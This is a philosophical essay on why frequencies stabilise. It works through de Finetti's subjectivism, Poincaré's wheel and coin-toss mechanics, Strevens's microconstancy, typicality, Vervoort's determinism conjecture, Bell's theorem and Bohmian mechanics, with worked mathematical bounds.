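Suppose a coin's tosses come out in alternating blocks of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last, so that the frequency of heads never settles. Someone who considered the tosses exchangeable was certain that this would not happen. Their beliefs were coherent but wrong. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) describes de Finetti's version of the law of large numbers as "a theorem about the mixture rather than a postulate about the world". This is meant as praise, because de Finetti's version makes the assumptions visible. But the theorem explains only why people expect frequencies to settle, not why frequencies actually settle.

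De Finetti replied that there is no further fact to explain. In 1933 he argued that everybody dismisses the possibility of a roulette wheel producing black for ever because a long run of black is one of an enormous number of series that people judge equally probable, and "there is no other reason". Only a cabalist, he thought, would imagine a superhuman law that stops exceptional series from happening. So when about half the spins come up black, we had every reason to expect that result, and if we still ask what made it happen, we are looking for the cabalist's law. He held that probability is always subjective, but said that the question of whether it is ever objective has no interest for concrete applications.

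This is a good answer to anyone who wants a guarantee. Believers in propensities cannot offer one either, since they too can only say that a fair coin's frequency will very probably settle. De Finetti can also accept more physical facts than his critics sometimes allow. Vervoort argues that the probabilities of molecular speeds in a gas must be objective because everyone measures the same temperature. But the temperature depends on the molecules' actual speeds, and de Finetti had no need to deny that these speeds, or the proportion of molecules moving at each one, are facts.

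The reply is harder to accept when some set-ups have stable frequencies and others do not. The physicists who studied bouncing oil drops searched for a long time before they found settings at which the frequencies stabilised. De Finetti can describe this as a search for conditions under which they were willing to treat the trials as exchangeable. But changing their minds would not have made the frequencies stabilise at the other settings. They found a difference between the settings that a theory of coherent belief cannot explain.

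Someone who expects radium atoms in Paris to decay twice as fast as those in London can likewise have coherent opinions. De Finetti would bet against this person and expect to win, but he could not say that the atoms had a fixed chance of decay that made the opinion mistaken before the results came in. He would also have to treat the agreement between laboratories as something physicists confidently expect, without a common chance to explain it. For coins, at least, Jaynes's approach lets us keep de Finetti's account of belief and still look for a physical explanation of stable frequencies. If the frequency of heads is a property of how the coin is tossed, the mechanics of the toss may explain why people who are not trying to cheat get heads about half the time.

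## How the dynamics of a wheel or coin produce stable frequencies

The mechanics of a toss can explain why most people get heads about half the time, provided their tosses vary fairly smoothly. Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré pioneered the argument in the late nineteenth century, and the mathematician Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s. It is called the method of arbitrary functions because almost any smooth spread of starting conditions gives nearly the same probabilities for the outcomes.

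### A red and black wheel

Poincaré's *Calcul des probabilités* (1912) describes a wheel with a very large number of equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it, and the starting speed determines which colour is at a fixed pointer when the wheel stops. A slightly faster spin carries the wheel one sector further and changes the result from red to black, and a slightly faster one still changes it back to red. If we mark all possible starting speeds on a line and colour each by its result, we get narrow alternating strips.

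Nobody spins a wheel at exactly the same speed every time. Let f be a curve such that the area under it between two speeds is the probability of a speed between them. The speeds that produce red form strips along the speed axis, and the probability of red is the total area under f above those strips. If the curve is nearly flat across a red strip and the black strip next to it, the areas above the two strips are nearly equal.

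To see how nearly, suppose that the speeds cover a range R, that every strip has width w, and that the slope of f is never steeper than L, up or down. Pair each red strip with the black strip to its right. For any speed v in the red strip, the speed v + w lies in the black one, and the heights of the curve at these two speeds differ by at most Lw. Since each strip has width w, the two areas differ by at most Lw². The range contains R/2w such pairs, so the total red and black areas differ by at most

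(R/2w) × Lw² = LRw/2.

The two totals add up to 1, so if they differ by some amount, each differs from one half by half that amount. Therefore

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ LRw/4.

With L = 1, R = 2 and w = 0.01, the bound is 0.005, so the probability of red lies between 0.495 and 0.505. A curve that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 meets these conditions. For this curve the probability is exactly one half, because black's small gain on the way up is cancelled by red's equal gain on the way down. A curve that only climbs can have an error as large as the bound.

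Poincaré's own proof uses the angle the wheel turns through instead of its speed. He compared the highest and lowest points of the curve across each pair of sectors, rather than points exactly one sector apart, so his bound is twice as large. Both bounds go to zero as the sectors narrow.

To get red much more often than black, a croupier would have to favour speeds in the red strips over speeds only 0.01 away. A curve that peaks at height 1 in the middle of every red strip and drops to 0 in the middle of every black one would give red three quarters of the time. Its slope is 100, a hundred times as steep as in the example, and few people can control their spin that precisely.

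This argument requires us to know that the curve's slope is limited. Poincaré wrote that if we knew nothing at all about the curve, we could not calculate anything.

Hopf and others pointed out that we need to know less about the curve as the spins get faster. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, the angle it turns through is proportional to the square of the starting speed, so the strips get narrower at higher speeds. In the limit of infinite speed, any spread of speeds that has a density gives red a probability of one half. The philosopher Michael Strevens objects in *Probability Out Of Determinism* that no human croupier spins beyond a certain speed, so it is unclear why the wheel's behaviour at infinite speed should matter. The bound above avoids this objection because it applies at ordinary speeds, but it requires a value for L.

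The same mathematics applies to Poincaré's next example, a large number of planets in nearly circular orbits. If each planet moves at its own constant speed and the speeds have a density, the planets will eventually be spread almost evenly around the circle, whatever their starting positions. Li (2023) proves a general version in *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin*, showing that if a quantity X has a density, the fractional part of tX approaches an even spread between 0 and 1 as t grows.

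### Keller's coin and the side that starts up

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed a coin of zero thickness that starts heads up, turns end over end about a horizontal axis and lands without bouncing. With upward speed u and spin ω, it stays in the air for a time 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and turns through an angle 2uω/g. It lands heads if this angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. The boundaries between heads and tails are therefore

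ω = (2n ± 1/2) × πg/(2u), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, explain that the boundaries between heads and tails are hyperbolae on a chart of the coin's upward speed u against its rate of spin ω, and that the bands between them narrow as the toss gets more vigorous. If a coin starts heads up, spins 40 times a second and stays up for half a second, it makes 20 turns and lands heads. At 41 turns a second it makes 20.5 turns and lands tails, so a change of 2.5 per cent reverses the result. Keller proved that the probability of heads tends to one half as both u and ω grow.

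Real coins also wobble. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed in 2007 that this makes a coin slightly more likely to land on the side that started up. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), a tutorial on the 2007 model, describes the wobble using an imaginary arrow that sticks straight out of the heads face. If we ignore air resistance, the coin's angular momentum points in a fixed direction throughout the flight. The arrow keeps a constant angle ψ to that direction and swings around it in a circle.

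If the coin starts heads up, the arrow first points straight up. Its height when it has gone an angle θ around the circle is

cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ.

The coin is heads up whenever this is positive. The second term is positive for half of each cycle, and the first is a constant that is never negative. So the coin spends more than half its flight heads up, unless ψ is 90 degrees. If ψ is 60 degrees, the height is 0.25 + 0.75 cos θ, which is negative for only 39 per cent of the cycle.

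The remaining step is the method of arbitrary functions again. In a vigorous toss, small differences in spin and timing spread the final value of θ almost evenly around the circle. The probability of landing on the starting side is then the share of the cycle that this side spends facing up. For ψ between 45 and 135 degrees this is

p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ).

| Angle ψ | Probability of landing on the starting side |
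|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 |
| 85° | 0.502 |
| 80° | 0.510 |
| 60° | 0.608 |
| 45° or less | 1 |

In the last row the coin wobbles without ever turning over, as in the trick Jaynes described. Diaconis and colleagues measured the angle in real tosses and estimated that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51 per cent of the time (50.83 per cent in Li's report). *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) later supported the prediction with a much larger experiment.

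The bias favours whichever side starts facing up. Someone who always starts with heads up should get heads about 51 per cent of the time, while someone who picks the starting side at random should get heads half the time with the same coin and flick. You couldn't predict this difference from the similarity of the coin's two faces alone.

Bouncing can make a toss fairer by adding randomness. So can uneven weight, and Li studied coins whose weight is uneven but symmetrical about the centre. The arrow on such a coin nods as it swings, so it sweeps out a ring instead of a circle. Li treats the toss as fair for a range of angles near 90 degrees, where the ring lies evenly about the centre, whereas a uniform coin is fair only at exactly 90 degrees.

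Thick coins show even more clearly that the mechanics matters. John von Neumann is said to have calculated that a coin will land on its edge a third of the time if its thickness is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, of its diameter. He presumably assumed that the coin is equally likely to have any orientation in space. But a coin that turns end over end passes only through orientations on a circle, and heads, tails and edge have equal shares of that circle when the thickness-to-diameter ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.577. Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, tossed coins of different thicknesses, and the results broadly agreed with the mechanical answer.

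A calculation like this, from the coin's shape and the laws of motion, gives a propensity the independent support it needs to be more than a name.

### Fine strips in constant proportions

Strevens uses the term "microconstant" for a property that wheels and coins share, and defines it for any mechanism. A mechanism is microconstant for an outcome if the same proportion of starting conditions leads to that outcome within any small range at least a few strips wide. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. It is one half for red on Poincaré's wheel, and would be one third if a third of the wheel's sectors were red. A wheel that wobbles on its axis may not be microconstant.

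Strevens calls a spread of starting conditions macroperiodic if it is roughly flat across any few neighbouring strips, whatever its shape on a larger scale. One croupier may spin hard, another gently, and a third may alternate between the two. If a mechanism is microconstant and the spread is macroperiodic, the probability of the outcome is close to the strike ratio.

Very different systems can all have stable frequencies if their starting conditions divide into fine strips in constant proportions. Wheels and coins obey different equations, and people set them going with different movements, but the division into fine strips makes most other details irrelevant. Stability is fragile in some systems because it depends on the strips being fine. If someone pushes the wheel so gently that it moves only a few sectors, the strips are wide compared with the variation in the pushes, and the frequency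 of red depends on who is pushing.

Strevens thinks that microconstancy also accounts for probabilities in statistical physics and population biology. These systems mostly produce their own starting conditions. A month in the life of an ecosystem starts with the animals wherever they were at the end of the previous month, as if each stop of a wheel determined the speed of its next spin. The idea is promising but much less secure than the explanation for coins, where we can calculate which starting conditions produce heads. It also doesn't apply to radium if, as the standard view of quantum mechanics holds, nothing about an atom's earlier state determines when it decays.

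### Why independence needs a further argument

The law of large numbers also requires something like independence between spins, which a smooth spread of speeds does not guarantee. Suppose someone picks a starting speed from a smooth spread, and a machine then repeats exactly that speed on every spin. Each spin on its own has a probability of about one half of landing on red, but all the spins give the same colour.

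Strevens's solution is to require the joint density of the speeds of several spins to be smooth. For two spins, we can draw a graph with the speed of the first along the bottom and the speed of the second up the side. The strips divide the graph into tiny squares of four kinds: red then red, red then black, black then red, and black then black. If the joint density is nearly flat across each block of four neighbouring squares, each kind has a probability of about 1/4, as independence requires. The machine fails this condition because all its pairs of speeds lie on the diagonal, which passes only through squares where the colours match.

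Each speed can depend strongly on the last even when there is almost no connection between one colour and the next. Suppose that a croupier's next speed is always within 0.2 of the last, with a density that rises in a straight line to a peak at the last speed and falls in the same way. The peak must have height 5 for the area to be 1, so the slope is 25. With a range of 0.4 and strips of width 0.01, the bound LRw/4 is 0.025. The next spin is therefore red with a probability between about 0.47 and 0.53, whatever the last speed was.

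If the probability of red stays within the same limits on every spin, whatever the earlier results, the frequency of red in a long series will very probably lie within roughly those limits, though it may drift between them. The frequency will settle at one half if red has a probability of one half on each spin and no two spins are correlated, because the variances then add as they do for independent trials.

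Smoothness for single spins does not guarantee any of this, as the machine shows. The explanation also requires that the speeds produced by the person spinning the wheel each vary by much more than the width of a strip, even when the earlier speeds are given. This is plausible for a human arm, but it doesn't follow from the mechanics of the wheel.

### Where the spread of speeds comes from

Poincaré's curve f is itself a probability density. He derives a probability for colours from a probability for speeds, and a critic can reasonably ask what makes the probability for speeds true. If the croupier's body is as deterministic as the wheel, that probability needs explaining as much as the probability for colours did.

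Strevens agrees, and replaces the probability density with a record of actual speeds. He divides the range of speeds into intervals about as wide as the strips, counts the spins in each, and draws a curve through the counts. If the curve is smooth enough, the speeds are macroperiodic, so this test doesn't require assuming a probability for them. On Strevens's definition, red has a probability equal to its strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant and the actual speeds in nearly all long series of spins on similar wheels are macroperiodic. The macroperiodicity must also be robust, meaning that it would have held if people had spun the wheel at other times or in somewhat different circumstances.

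Strevens adds the last condition to exclude accidents. Suppose an urn contains equal numbers of red and white balls, but by a fluke 90 per cent of the 10,000 draws ever made from it are red. Strevens argues that another 500 draws would probably have given about half red, so the 90 per cent does not reflect how the urn works. Anyone who identifies probability with actual frequency has to say instead that red has a probability of 0.9. For coins, Strevens thinks human physiology explains why the speeds would have stayed macroperiodic.

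This explanation risks being circular. If the intervals are as wide as the strips, saying that neighbouring intervals contain similar numbers of spins is close to saying that red and black came up about equally often, which is what we wanted to explain. But from the same record of speeds, we can also predict that the croupier would get red a third of the time on a wheel with a third of its sectors red. One fact about how the croupier spins the wheel therefore explains the frequencies on many different wheels, rather than just restating the frequencies on one.

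Strevens lets readers choose whether to require that actual speeds be macroperiodic or only that they tend to be. Under the stricter requirement, a probability always implies something about what happens in the world. Under the weaker one, a coin can have a probability of one half of landing heads even in a world where nearly all its tosses land heads, as believers in propensities want. Strevens holds that no account can have both advantages.

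Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, takes the starting probabilities to be degrees of belief, following a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage. Two people may disagree considerably about how fast the croupier will spin. If both their opinions are as smooth as in the example above, each gives red a probability within 0.005 of one half, so the wheel's dynamics leaves them at most 0.01 apart on the probability of red. Myrvold calls the resulting probability an epistemic chance, because it depends on both reasonable belief and physical facts. He does not need every possible opinion to converge, and he expects agreement only about things people can feasibly measure. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, likewise gets the starting probabilities from reasonable belief.

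Myrvold can use the strips to explain what distinguishes set-ups with stable frequencies from the rest, which de Finetti could not do. On a wheel that turns through only a few sectors, reasonable people would continue to disagree about the probability of red. But nobody's opinion affects the speed of the wheel, so to explain why the frequency settles, Myrvold still needs the actual speeds to be smoothly distributed, which is the fact that Strevens starts from.

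In *The Method of Arbitrary Functions*, Chloé de Canson argues that neither the frequentist nor the subjectivist version of the method gives an objective basis for probabilities in a deterministic world. Even if this is right, it does not undermine the explanation of stable frequencies, because a smooth record of speeds leads to about as many reds as blacks whether or not we call the result a probability.

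### Typical universes

Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, starts from the initial state of the whole universe. He borrows an idea from Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why ice melts in a warm room and never re-forms by itself. The laws of motion permit both melting and re-forming, but nearly all the arrangements of molecules that look like melting ice lead to more melting. Physicists call behaviour typical if nearly all possible initial conditions produce it. Defining "nearly all" requires a measure, λ, which gives the size of any set of initial conditions.

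In a deterministic world, the initial state x of the universe determines every coin toss that will ever happen. Let Xₖ(x) be 1 if toss k lands heads and 0 otherwise. Hubert defines the probability of heads as p if the toss is repeatable without limit in principle, the tosses are uncorrelated, and for every ε > 0

λ(|(X₁(x) + … + Xₙ(x))/n − p| < ε) → 1 as n grows.

This looks exactly like the weak law of large numbers, but λ is now the size of a set of universes and not a probability. Interpreting λ this way offers another way out of the regress that Prosper stopped by treating the outer probability as a degree of belief. Hubert accepts von Mises's conclusion that a single toss has no objective probability, and leaves single cases to subjective theories. He also has an answer to Hájek's objection that there is no fact about how an endless series of tosses would turn out, because in a deterministic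 theory the laws and the initial state determine every outcome.

Strevens takes it as given that the speeds of people's spins are smoothly spread, and Hubert thinks his account can explain why. On his account, smooth spreads are typical, and a universe in which croupiers' speeds clustered in the red strips would be atypical. However, nobody has derived from Newton's laws that smooth spreads are typical in a universe that contains croupiers, and Hubert grants that such calculations are mostly impossible in practice. Calculations like Poincaré's and Keller's make the claim plausible, but they begin with a smooth spread of speeds.

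Hubert quotes the physicist Sheldon Goldstein, who says that a measure of typicality should only tell us which sets are small enough to ignore, and that it is meaningless to ask whether a set has size 1/2 or 3/4. But the usual proof of the law of large numbers requires λ to assign size 1/2 to heads on each toss and to make different tosses uncorrelated. So λ has to behave like an ordinary probability in the proof, even if we interpret only the final result.

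The most serious objection is that what counts as typical depends on the measure, as Fröhlich and colleagues stressed for endless series. Physicists normally use the Liouville measure, which extends the ordinary idea of volume to the positions and momenta of particles. Hubert replies that many other measures would do as well, because the same things are typical under every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to the Liouville measure. Such a measure gives size zero to every set that has size zero under the Liouville measure.

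That agreement covers sets of size zero, which is enough for endless series, but it does not cover very small sets of positive size, which are the ones that matter for any series people can observe. On Poincaré's wheel, for example, a density that is uniform across the red strips and zero on the black ones is absolutely continuous with respect to ordinary length, but it makes red certain. Similarly, an absolutely continuous measure can give a size of 0.99 to a set of universes whose Liouville size is one in a billion.

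Strevens faces a version of this problem, and admits that microconstancy depends on how we measure the starting conditions. If we invent a scale of speed on which every red strip is three times as long as every black one, the strike ratio for red is three quarters, and speeds spread evenly on that scale would produce red three quarters of the time. His robustness condition also needs a measure over possible ways of spinning the wheel. He chooses standard measures, such as those of time and distance, because they fit how people ordinarily judge what would have happened.

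Strevens has the better reply, at least for wheels and coins, because he can test the choice of scale. If we time a croupier's spins, we can see whether the speeds are distributed smoothly on the ordinary scale or on the invented one. Nobody can run a comparable test on initial states of the universe, since only one of them occurred. The laws of motion preserve the Liouville measure, so a defender of typicality can defend it as the natural choice. This property makes the measure convenient for physics, but does not explain why the actual universe should have started in a region that is large by this measure.

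## Whether stable frequencies point to hidden causes or irreducible chance

A wheel's frequencies can stabilize even though nothing in the wheel happens by chance. Vervoort suspects the same of everything that passes the test, including radioactive atoms. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, however, nothing determines when an atom decays, and its chance of decaying is a basic fact about it.

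In *Does Chance hide Necessity?*, Vervoort (2013) notes that diffusing dyes, populations, games of chance and electrons have little in common, yet their frequencies all converge on fixed ratios and follow the same rules of probability. The only explanation Vervoort can imagine is that deterministic laws govern the parts of every such system. In 2026 Vervoort still considered this a conjecture.

Deterministic laws alone could not explain why frequencies settle. A fixed rule can generate the doubling blocks of heads and tails, whose frequencies never settle, and even the stable frequencies of Poincaré's wheel depend on a smooth spread of speeds. So if every system were deterministic, we would still have to explain why so many have starting conditions that produce stable frequencies.

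### Vervoort's arguments for determinism

The first of Vervoort's four arguments for the conjecture is that it is simpler, because the world would contain one kind of event instead of two. Some probabilities already come from deterministic processes. In fluid mechanics, every particle in a turbulent river follows a definite path, but the particles' positions have stable frequencies. Physicists also simulate random processes on computers, using "random" numbers that come from a fixed formula. Vervoort suggests that all probabilities might come from deterministic processes too.

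This is a good reason to look for hidden causes, but a world of irreducible chance would be just as uniform. Vervoort himself describes a deterministic theory as a special case of a probabilistic one, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Someone who believes in quantum chance can say that chance also governs the river's particles, with probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

Vervoort's definition of probability describes experiments in causal terms, mentioning conditions that people apply and events that an experiment generates. He also infers from this language that something causes frequencies to stabilise, though he leaves readers to decide how strong the hint is. It seems very weak. A physicist who excites an atom causes it to emit a photon sooner or later, but it doesn't follow that anything causes the atom to emit it at one moment rather than another.

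The third argument is more interesting. In his 1933 book, Kolmogorov wrote that one of the most important problems in the philosophy of science was to find the premises that would let us regard events as independent. Textbooks usually just assume that two dice are independent. Vervoort proposes that each result is a function of its causes:

y₁ = f(x₁, …, xₙ) and y₂ = g(xₙ₊₁, …, xᵣ).

If the two lists share no causes, the results are independent. Vervoort (2020), in *The hypothesis of “hidden variables” as a unifying principle in physics*, adds that people who reject hidden causes have no answer to Kolmogorov's question.

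But separate lists are not enough, because the causes on one list must also be independent of those on the other. Two lamps with separate batteries and timers may both light up every odd second. A determinist will reply that the lamps have a common cause, perhaps the person who set the timers. But if we trace causes back that far, everything has common causes. Vervoort (2018), in *Probability theory as a physical theory points to superdeterminism*, accepts this and argues that all events have causes going back to the Big Bang and are in principle correlated. Then no two events meet his condition for independence, not even the throws of two dice. He suggests that the correlations become negligible for large objects. That may be true, but we then need some other way to tell when events are independent.

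Common causes do not always make events dependent either. When three fair coins are tossed, the event that the first two match and the event that the last two match each have probability 1/2. They occur together with probability 1/4, so they are independent, although both depend on the second coin.

People who believe in irreducible chance can also say why two radium atoms decay independently: neither affects the other, and no earlier event alters both of their chances. This is much the same answer as Vervoort's, except that it does not assume determinism.

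### The central limit theorem

Vervoort's fourth argument is about the bell curve, which describes measurement errors, people's heights and many other quantities. The central limit theorem explains why it is so common. Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and have the same distribution, with mean μ and a finite variance σ². Then for every number z,

P((X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ)/(σ√n) ≤ z) → Φ(z) as n grows,

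where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. A single die is equally likely to show any of its faces, but the total of 100 dice is close to a bell curve around 350, and about 96 per cent of such totals lie between 316 and 384. Other versions of the theorem allow the inputs to have different distributions, as long as no few of them dominate the sum.

Textbooks often describe the inputs as causes. A person's height, for example, is the effect of many small influences. Vervoort concludes that "anything that has many causes will look probabilistic" and is tempted to suppose that all probabilities arise this way.

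The theorem cannot support this, because it assumes that its inputs already have probabilities. It explains why a sum of inputs with stable distributions has a bell-shaped distribution, but not why the inputs' distributions are stable. Vervoort quotes von Mises's maxim to this effect, "Probability in, probability out", in the same work.

Vervoort offers an example with no apparent randomness in the inputs. Five variables each run through five values in a regular order, and their sum closely follows a bell curve. This holds if the variables turn like the wheels of an odometer, so that all 3,125 combinations occur equally often. With the values 1 to 5, the sum is 15 about 12 per cent of the time and 5 only once per cycle. But if all five variables move up together, the sum is always 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25, each a fifth of the time. Both arrangements are deterministic, but the first gives a bell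 curve because each combination occurs as often as it would if the variables were independent.

The theorem also holds if the inputs are irreducibly random. Suppose that each atom in a lump of radium has an irreducible chance of decaying in the next second. The number of decays per second is a sum of many independent values, 1 for each atom that decays and 0 for each that doesn't, so the counts from many seconds will closely follow a bell curve. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) also attributes the curve to the statistical order of large numbers and not to determinism.

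Many independent causes do not always produce a steady average, let alone a bell curve. Imagine a lighthouse one kilometre from a long straight shore. It flashes in random directions, all equally likely among those that reach the shore. If x is the distance in kilometres from the nearest point on the shore, counted as negative to the left, the flashes have the density

1/(π(1 + x²)),

which mathematicians call the Cauchy distribution. Half the flashes land within a kilometre of the nearest point, but a few land so far away that the variance is infinite.

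The average of n flashes has exactly the same distribution as one flash. To see this, we can use the fact that the expected value of e^(itX) identifies a distribution. For one flash it is e^(−|t|). For the average of n independent flashes it is

(e^(−|t|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|t|),

which is the same function. The average position of a million flashes is therefore more than a kilometre from the nearest point half the time, just as a single flash is. The frequency of flashes within a kilometre does settle at one half, because each flash scores only 0 or 1. Whether an average settles thus depends on how the inputs are distributed, and not merely on there being many of them.

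Vervoort also asks mathematicians whether the theorem extends to almost any function of many independent causes. In general it does not. Multiplying many independent positive factors, instead of adding them, usually produces a lopsided distribution with a long right tail.

### What Primas's theorem proves

Primas, in *Basic elements and problems of probability theory*, appears to make a much stronger claim, that random events obey the laws of chance if and only if they can be reduced to deterministic events, which may be hidden. But Primas writes that nobody can demonstrate that deterministic events physically produce the random ones. If the claim meant that they do, the orderly decay of radium would prove that hidden causes exist.

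Primas uses "the laws of chance" to mean the usual axioms of probability. Franz Kamber proved that any system of probabilities that satisfies these axioms can, at least mathematically, form part of a larger deterministic system. Every quantity has a definite value in each state of the larger system, and the original probabilities are averages over those states.

It is easy to construct a hidden cause that would produce a coin's stable frequencies. The model has a card for every possible endless series of heads and tails, and a probability distribution over the cards that makes the tosses independent with the right chance of heads. Someone draws one card, and its nth entry fixes toss n, so nothing is left to chance after the draw. This works even if the real coin is irreducibly random, because the card only has to list what the coin will do.

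The theorem therefore shows that we can always describe chance as ignorance of a hidden list, but it doesn't show that such a list exists. Primas grants that the larger system is never unique, that usually nobody can construct it, and that its hidden states may not be real. The theorem also doesn't explain why frequencies settle, because some of the cards list series whose frequencies never settle.

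A simple mechanism can replace the hidden list. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, records heads if the number is below 1/2 and tails otherwise, then doubles the number, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it produces 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so the record begins heads, tails, heads, heads, tails. If the starting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcomes are independent, and heads and tails each have probability 1/2. Every pattern of heads and tails therefore has the same probability as it would with an irreducibly random fair coin, even though the rule is deterministic.

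*Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2013) calls a deterministic system and a random process "observationally equivalent" when they give the same predictions when observed. Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, proves that many descriptions scientists use are equivalent in this sense. She concludes that we cannot choose between them by comparing their probability distributions, which are the same. If she is right, a stable frequency alone cannot be evidence for or against hidden causes.

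### The Born rule

The case for irreducible chance rests mainly on quantum mechanics. The theory describes a particle by a wave function, which gives each possible result of a measurement a number called its amplitude. According to the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If a particle's spin is definitely up along one axis, the probability of finding it up along another axis at an angle θ is

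cos²(θ/2).

This is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. When physicists repeat the measurement on similarly prepared particles, the frequencies settle near these values.

On the standard view, the wave function is a complete description, and two particles with the same wave function may give different results without differing beforehand. Vervoort finds it hard to accept that nothing causes a spin to come out up rather than down. But he is objecting to unexplained single results, and frequencies can settle even if nothing explains the single results. For independent trials, the law of large numbers applies to the Born rule's probabilities as it does to any others.

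### Bell's theorem

In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that hidden lists face a difficulty when the same list has to cover several possible measurements. Suppose a source repeatedly sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice measures her particle's spin along one of two directions, a or a′, and Bob measures his along b or b′. They record up as +1 and down as −1.

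Let λ be a hidden state that determines the results, A(a) or A(a′) for Alice and B(b) or B(b′) for Bob. Alice's result does not depend on Bob's choice of direction, nor his on hers, which is the assumption of locality. Then for each hidden state,

A(a)B(b) + A(a)B(b′) + A(a′)B(b) − A(a′)B(b′)
= A(a)[B(b) + B(b′)] + A(a′)[B(b) − B(b′)],

and this is always 2 or −2. Bob's two possible results are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2.

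Now let M(a, b) be the average product of the results when Alice chooses a and Bob chooses b. If the hidden states have the same distribution whatever directions they choose, we can average the expression above over those states. This gives a version of Bell's inequality:

−2 ≤ M(a, b) + M(a, b′) + M(a′, b) − M(a′, b′) ≤ 2.

For suitably prepared pairs, quantum mechanics gives M(a, b) = cos(a − b). If a is 0 degrees, a′ is 90, b is 45 and b′ is −45, the first three averages are about 0.71 and the last is about −0.71. The sum is 2√2, or about 2.83, which local hidden causes cannot produce. Experiments have agreed with quantum mechanics, including one in which the two measurements were 144 kilometres apart.

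We can also express the result as a frequency. A trial counts as a success if the two results match, except when Alice chooses a′ and Bob chooses b′, in which case they must differ. If all four combinations of directions are equally common, local hidden causes allow a success rate of at most 75 per cent in the long run. Quantum mechanics predicts about 85 per cent. Alice's results alone can't show this difference, since half of them are +1 whichever direction she chooses.

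Bell's theorem excludes local theories of chance as well as local deterministic ones, though people often take it to refute determinism. Suppose the hidden state fixes only the probabilities of Alice's and Bob's results, and each result then occurs by chance, independently of what happens on the other side. We could use Primas's trick again and replace those chance events with instructions that the particles carry from the start, so the same bound would apply. Standard quantum mechanics exceeds the bound because it treats the two particles as one system with linked results, not simply because it contains chance.

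Frequentists have objected to the use of probability in the proof. *Remarks on the use of objective probabilities in Bell-CHSH inequalities* (Solis-Labastida, Hirsch and Gastelum, 2022) distinguishes a version that gives every pair of particles results for all four directions, though Alice and Bob can measure only two of them. Von Mises would have rejected this version. He gave the example of a tennis player with an 80 per cent chance of winning a tournament in London and a 70 per cent chance of winning one in New York that begins on the same day. These can't be added to give a 150 per cent chance of winning one or the other, because they belong to different collectives. But a frequentist can avoid the problem by reading each A and B as the average result among trials with a given hidden state and direction. The same bound then follows if we still assume locality and that the directions are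 chosen independently of the hidden state.

Khrennikov, in *Einstein and Bell, von Mises and Kolmogorov*, questions whether the hidden states have stable frequencies. If two of them both lead to +1, their shares could fluctuate while the sum, and therefore the frequency of +1, stayed the same. This is a good point against Vervoort's picture, because observed frequencies could then be stable even if the hidden ones were not. But it is not enough to escape Bell's theorem. If Alice and Bob choose their directions at random on every trial, they sample the four products fairly even when the hidden frequencies drift, and a long series will still very probably stay within the bound or close to it.

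### Bohmian mechanics

Bohmian mechanics exceeds the bound and is deterministic. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and the wave function ψ guides them. A single particle of mass m, ignoring spin, has the velocity

v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ describes how the wave function changes from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part. If the positions of many particles start out with the density |ψ|², which is the Born rule for position, this equation keeps them distributed that way as the wave changes. Measurements end in the positions of things such as pointers or marks on a screen, so all their results have the frequencies that the Born rule gives.

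In the spin measurement at 60 degrees, a magnet splits the particle's wave into an upper part with three quarters of the total weight and a lower part with one quarter. In a simple one-dimensional model the paths cannot cross, so particles that start in the top three quarters of the wave, measured by |ψ|², go up and the others go down. No chance is involved after the start, and the frequency of "up" is 0.75.

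Here too, determinism alone does not explain the frequency, because the theory must also assume the right starting distribution. Almost any smooth spread of speeds produces the same frequencies on Poincaré's wheel, but if the particles began mostly near the bottom of the wave, fewer than three quarters of them would go up. Defenders argue that the |ψ|² distribution is typical, but they have to answer the earlier objections to typicality.

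Bohmian mechanics is nonlocal. When two particles are entangled, as in Bell's experiment, the velocity of one depends on where the other is at that moment, however far away. Nobody can use this to send a message if the positions follow |ψ|², because people cannot then know or control them precisely enough. Scardigli (2019), in *Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will*, notes that Bohmian mechanics works at least where relativity doesn't matter, and that people reject it mainly because it is deterministic and nonlocal. Nonlocality is a serious drawback, but standard quantum mechanics also predicts correlations that no local theory can explain.

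### Superdeterminism

Superdeterminists keep both determinism and locality, but deny that the hidden states are independent of the choice of directions. In von Mises's terms, choosing directions divides the trials into four groups, and Bell's theorem requires each hidden state to have the same frequency in every group, just as a gambler who picks tosses by consulting a second coin is required to get the usual share of heads. Superdeterminists think these frequencies differ between groups.

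The proof only needs the measurement choices to be statistically unrelated to the particles. Experimenters could choose by rolling dice, even deterministic ones, as long as nothing links the dice to the hidden states. People often defend this independence by appealing to free will, though, and Scardigli reports that, according to the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, Bell said his inequalities would not follow if free will did not exist.

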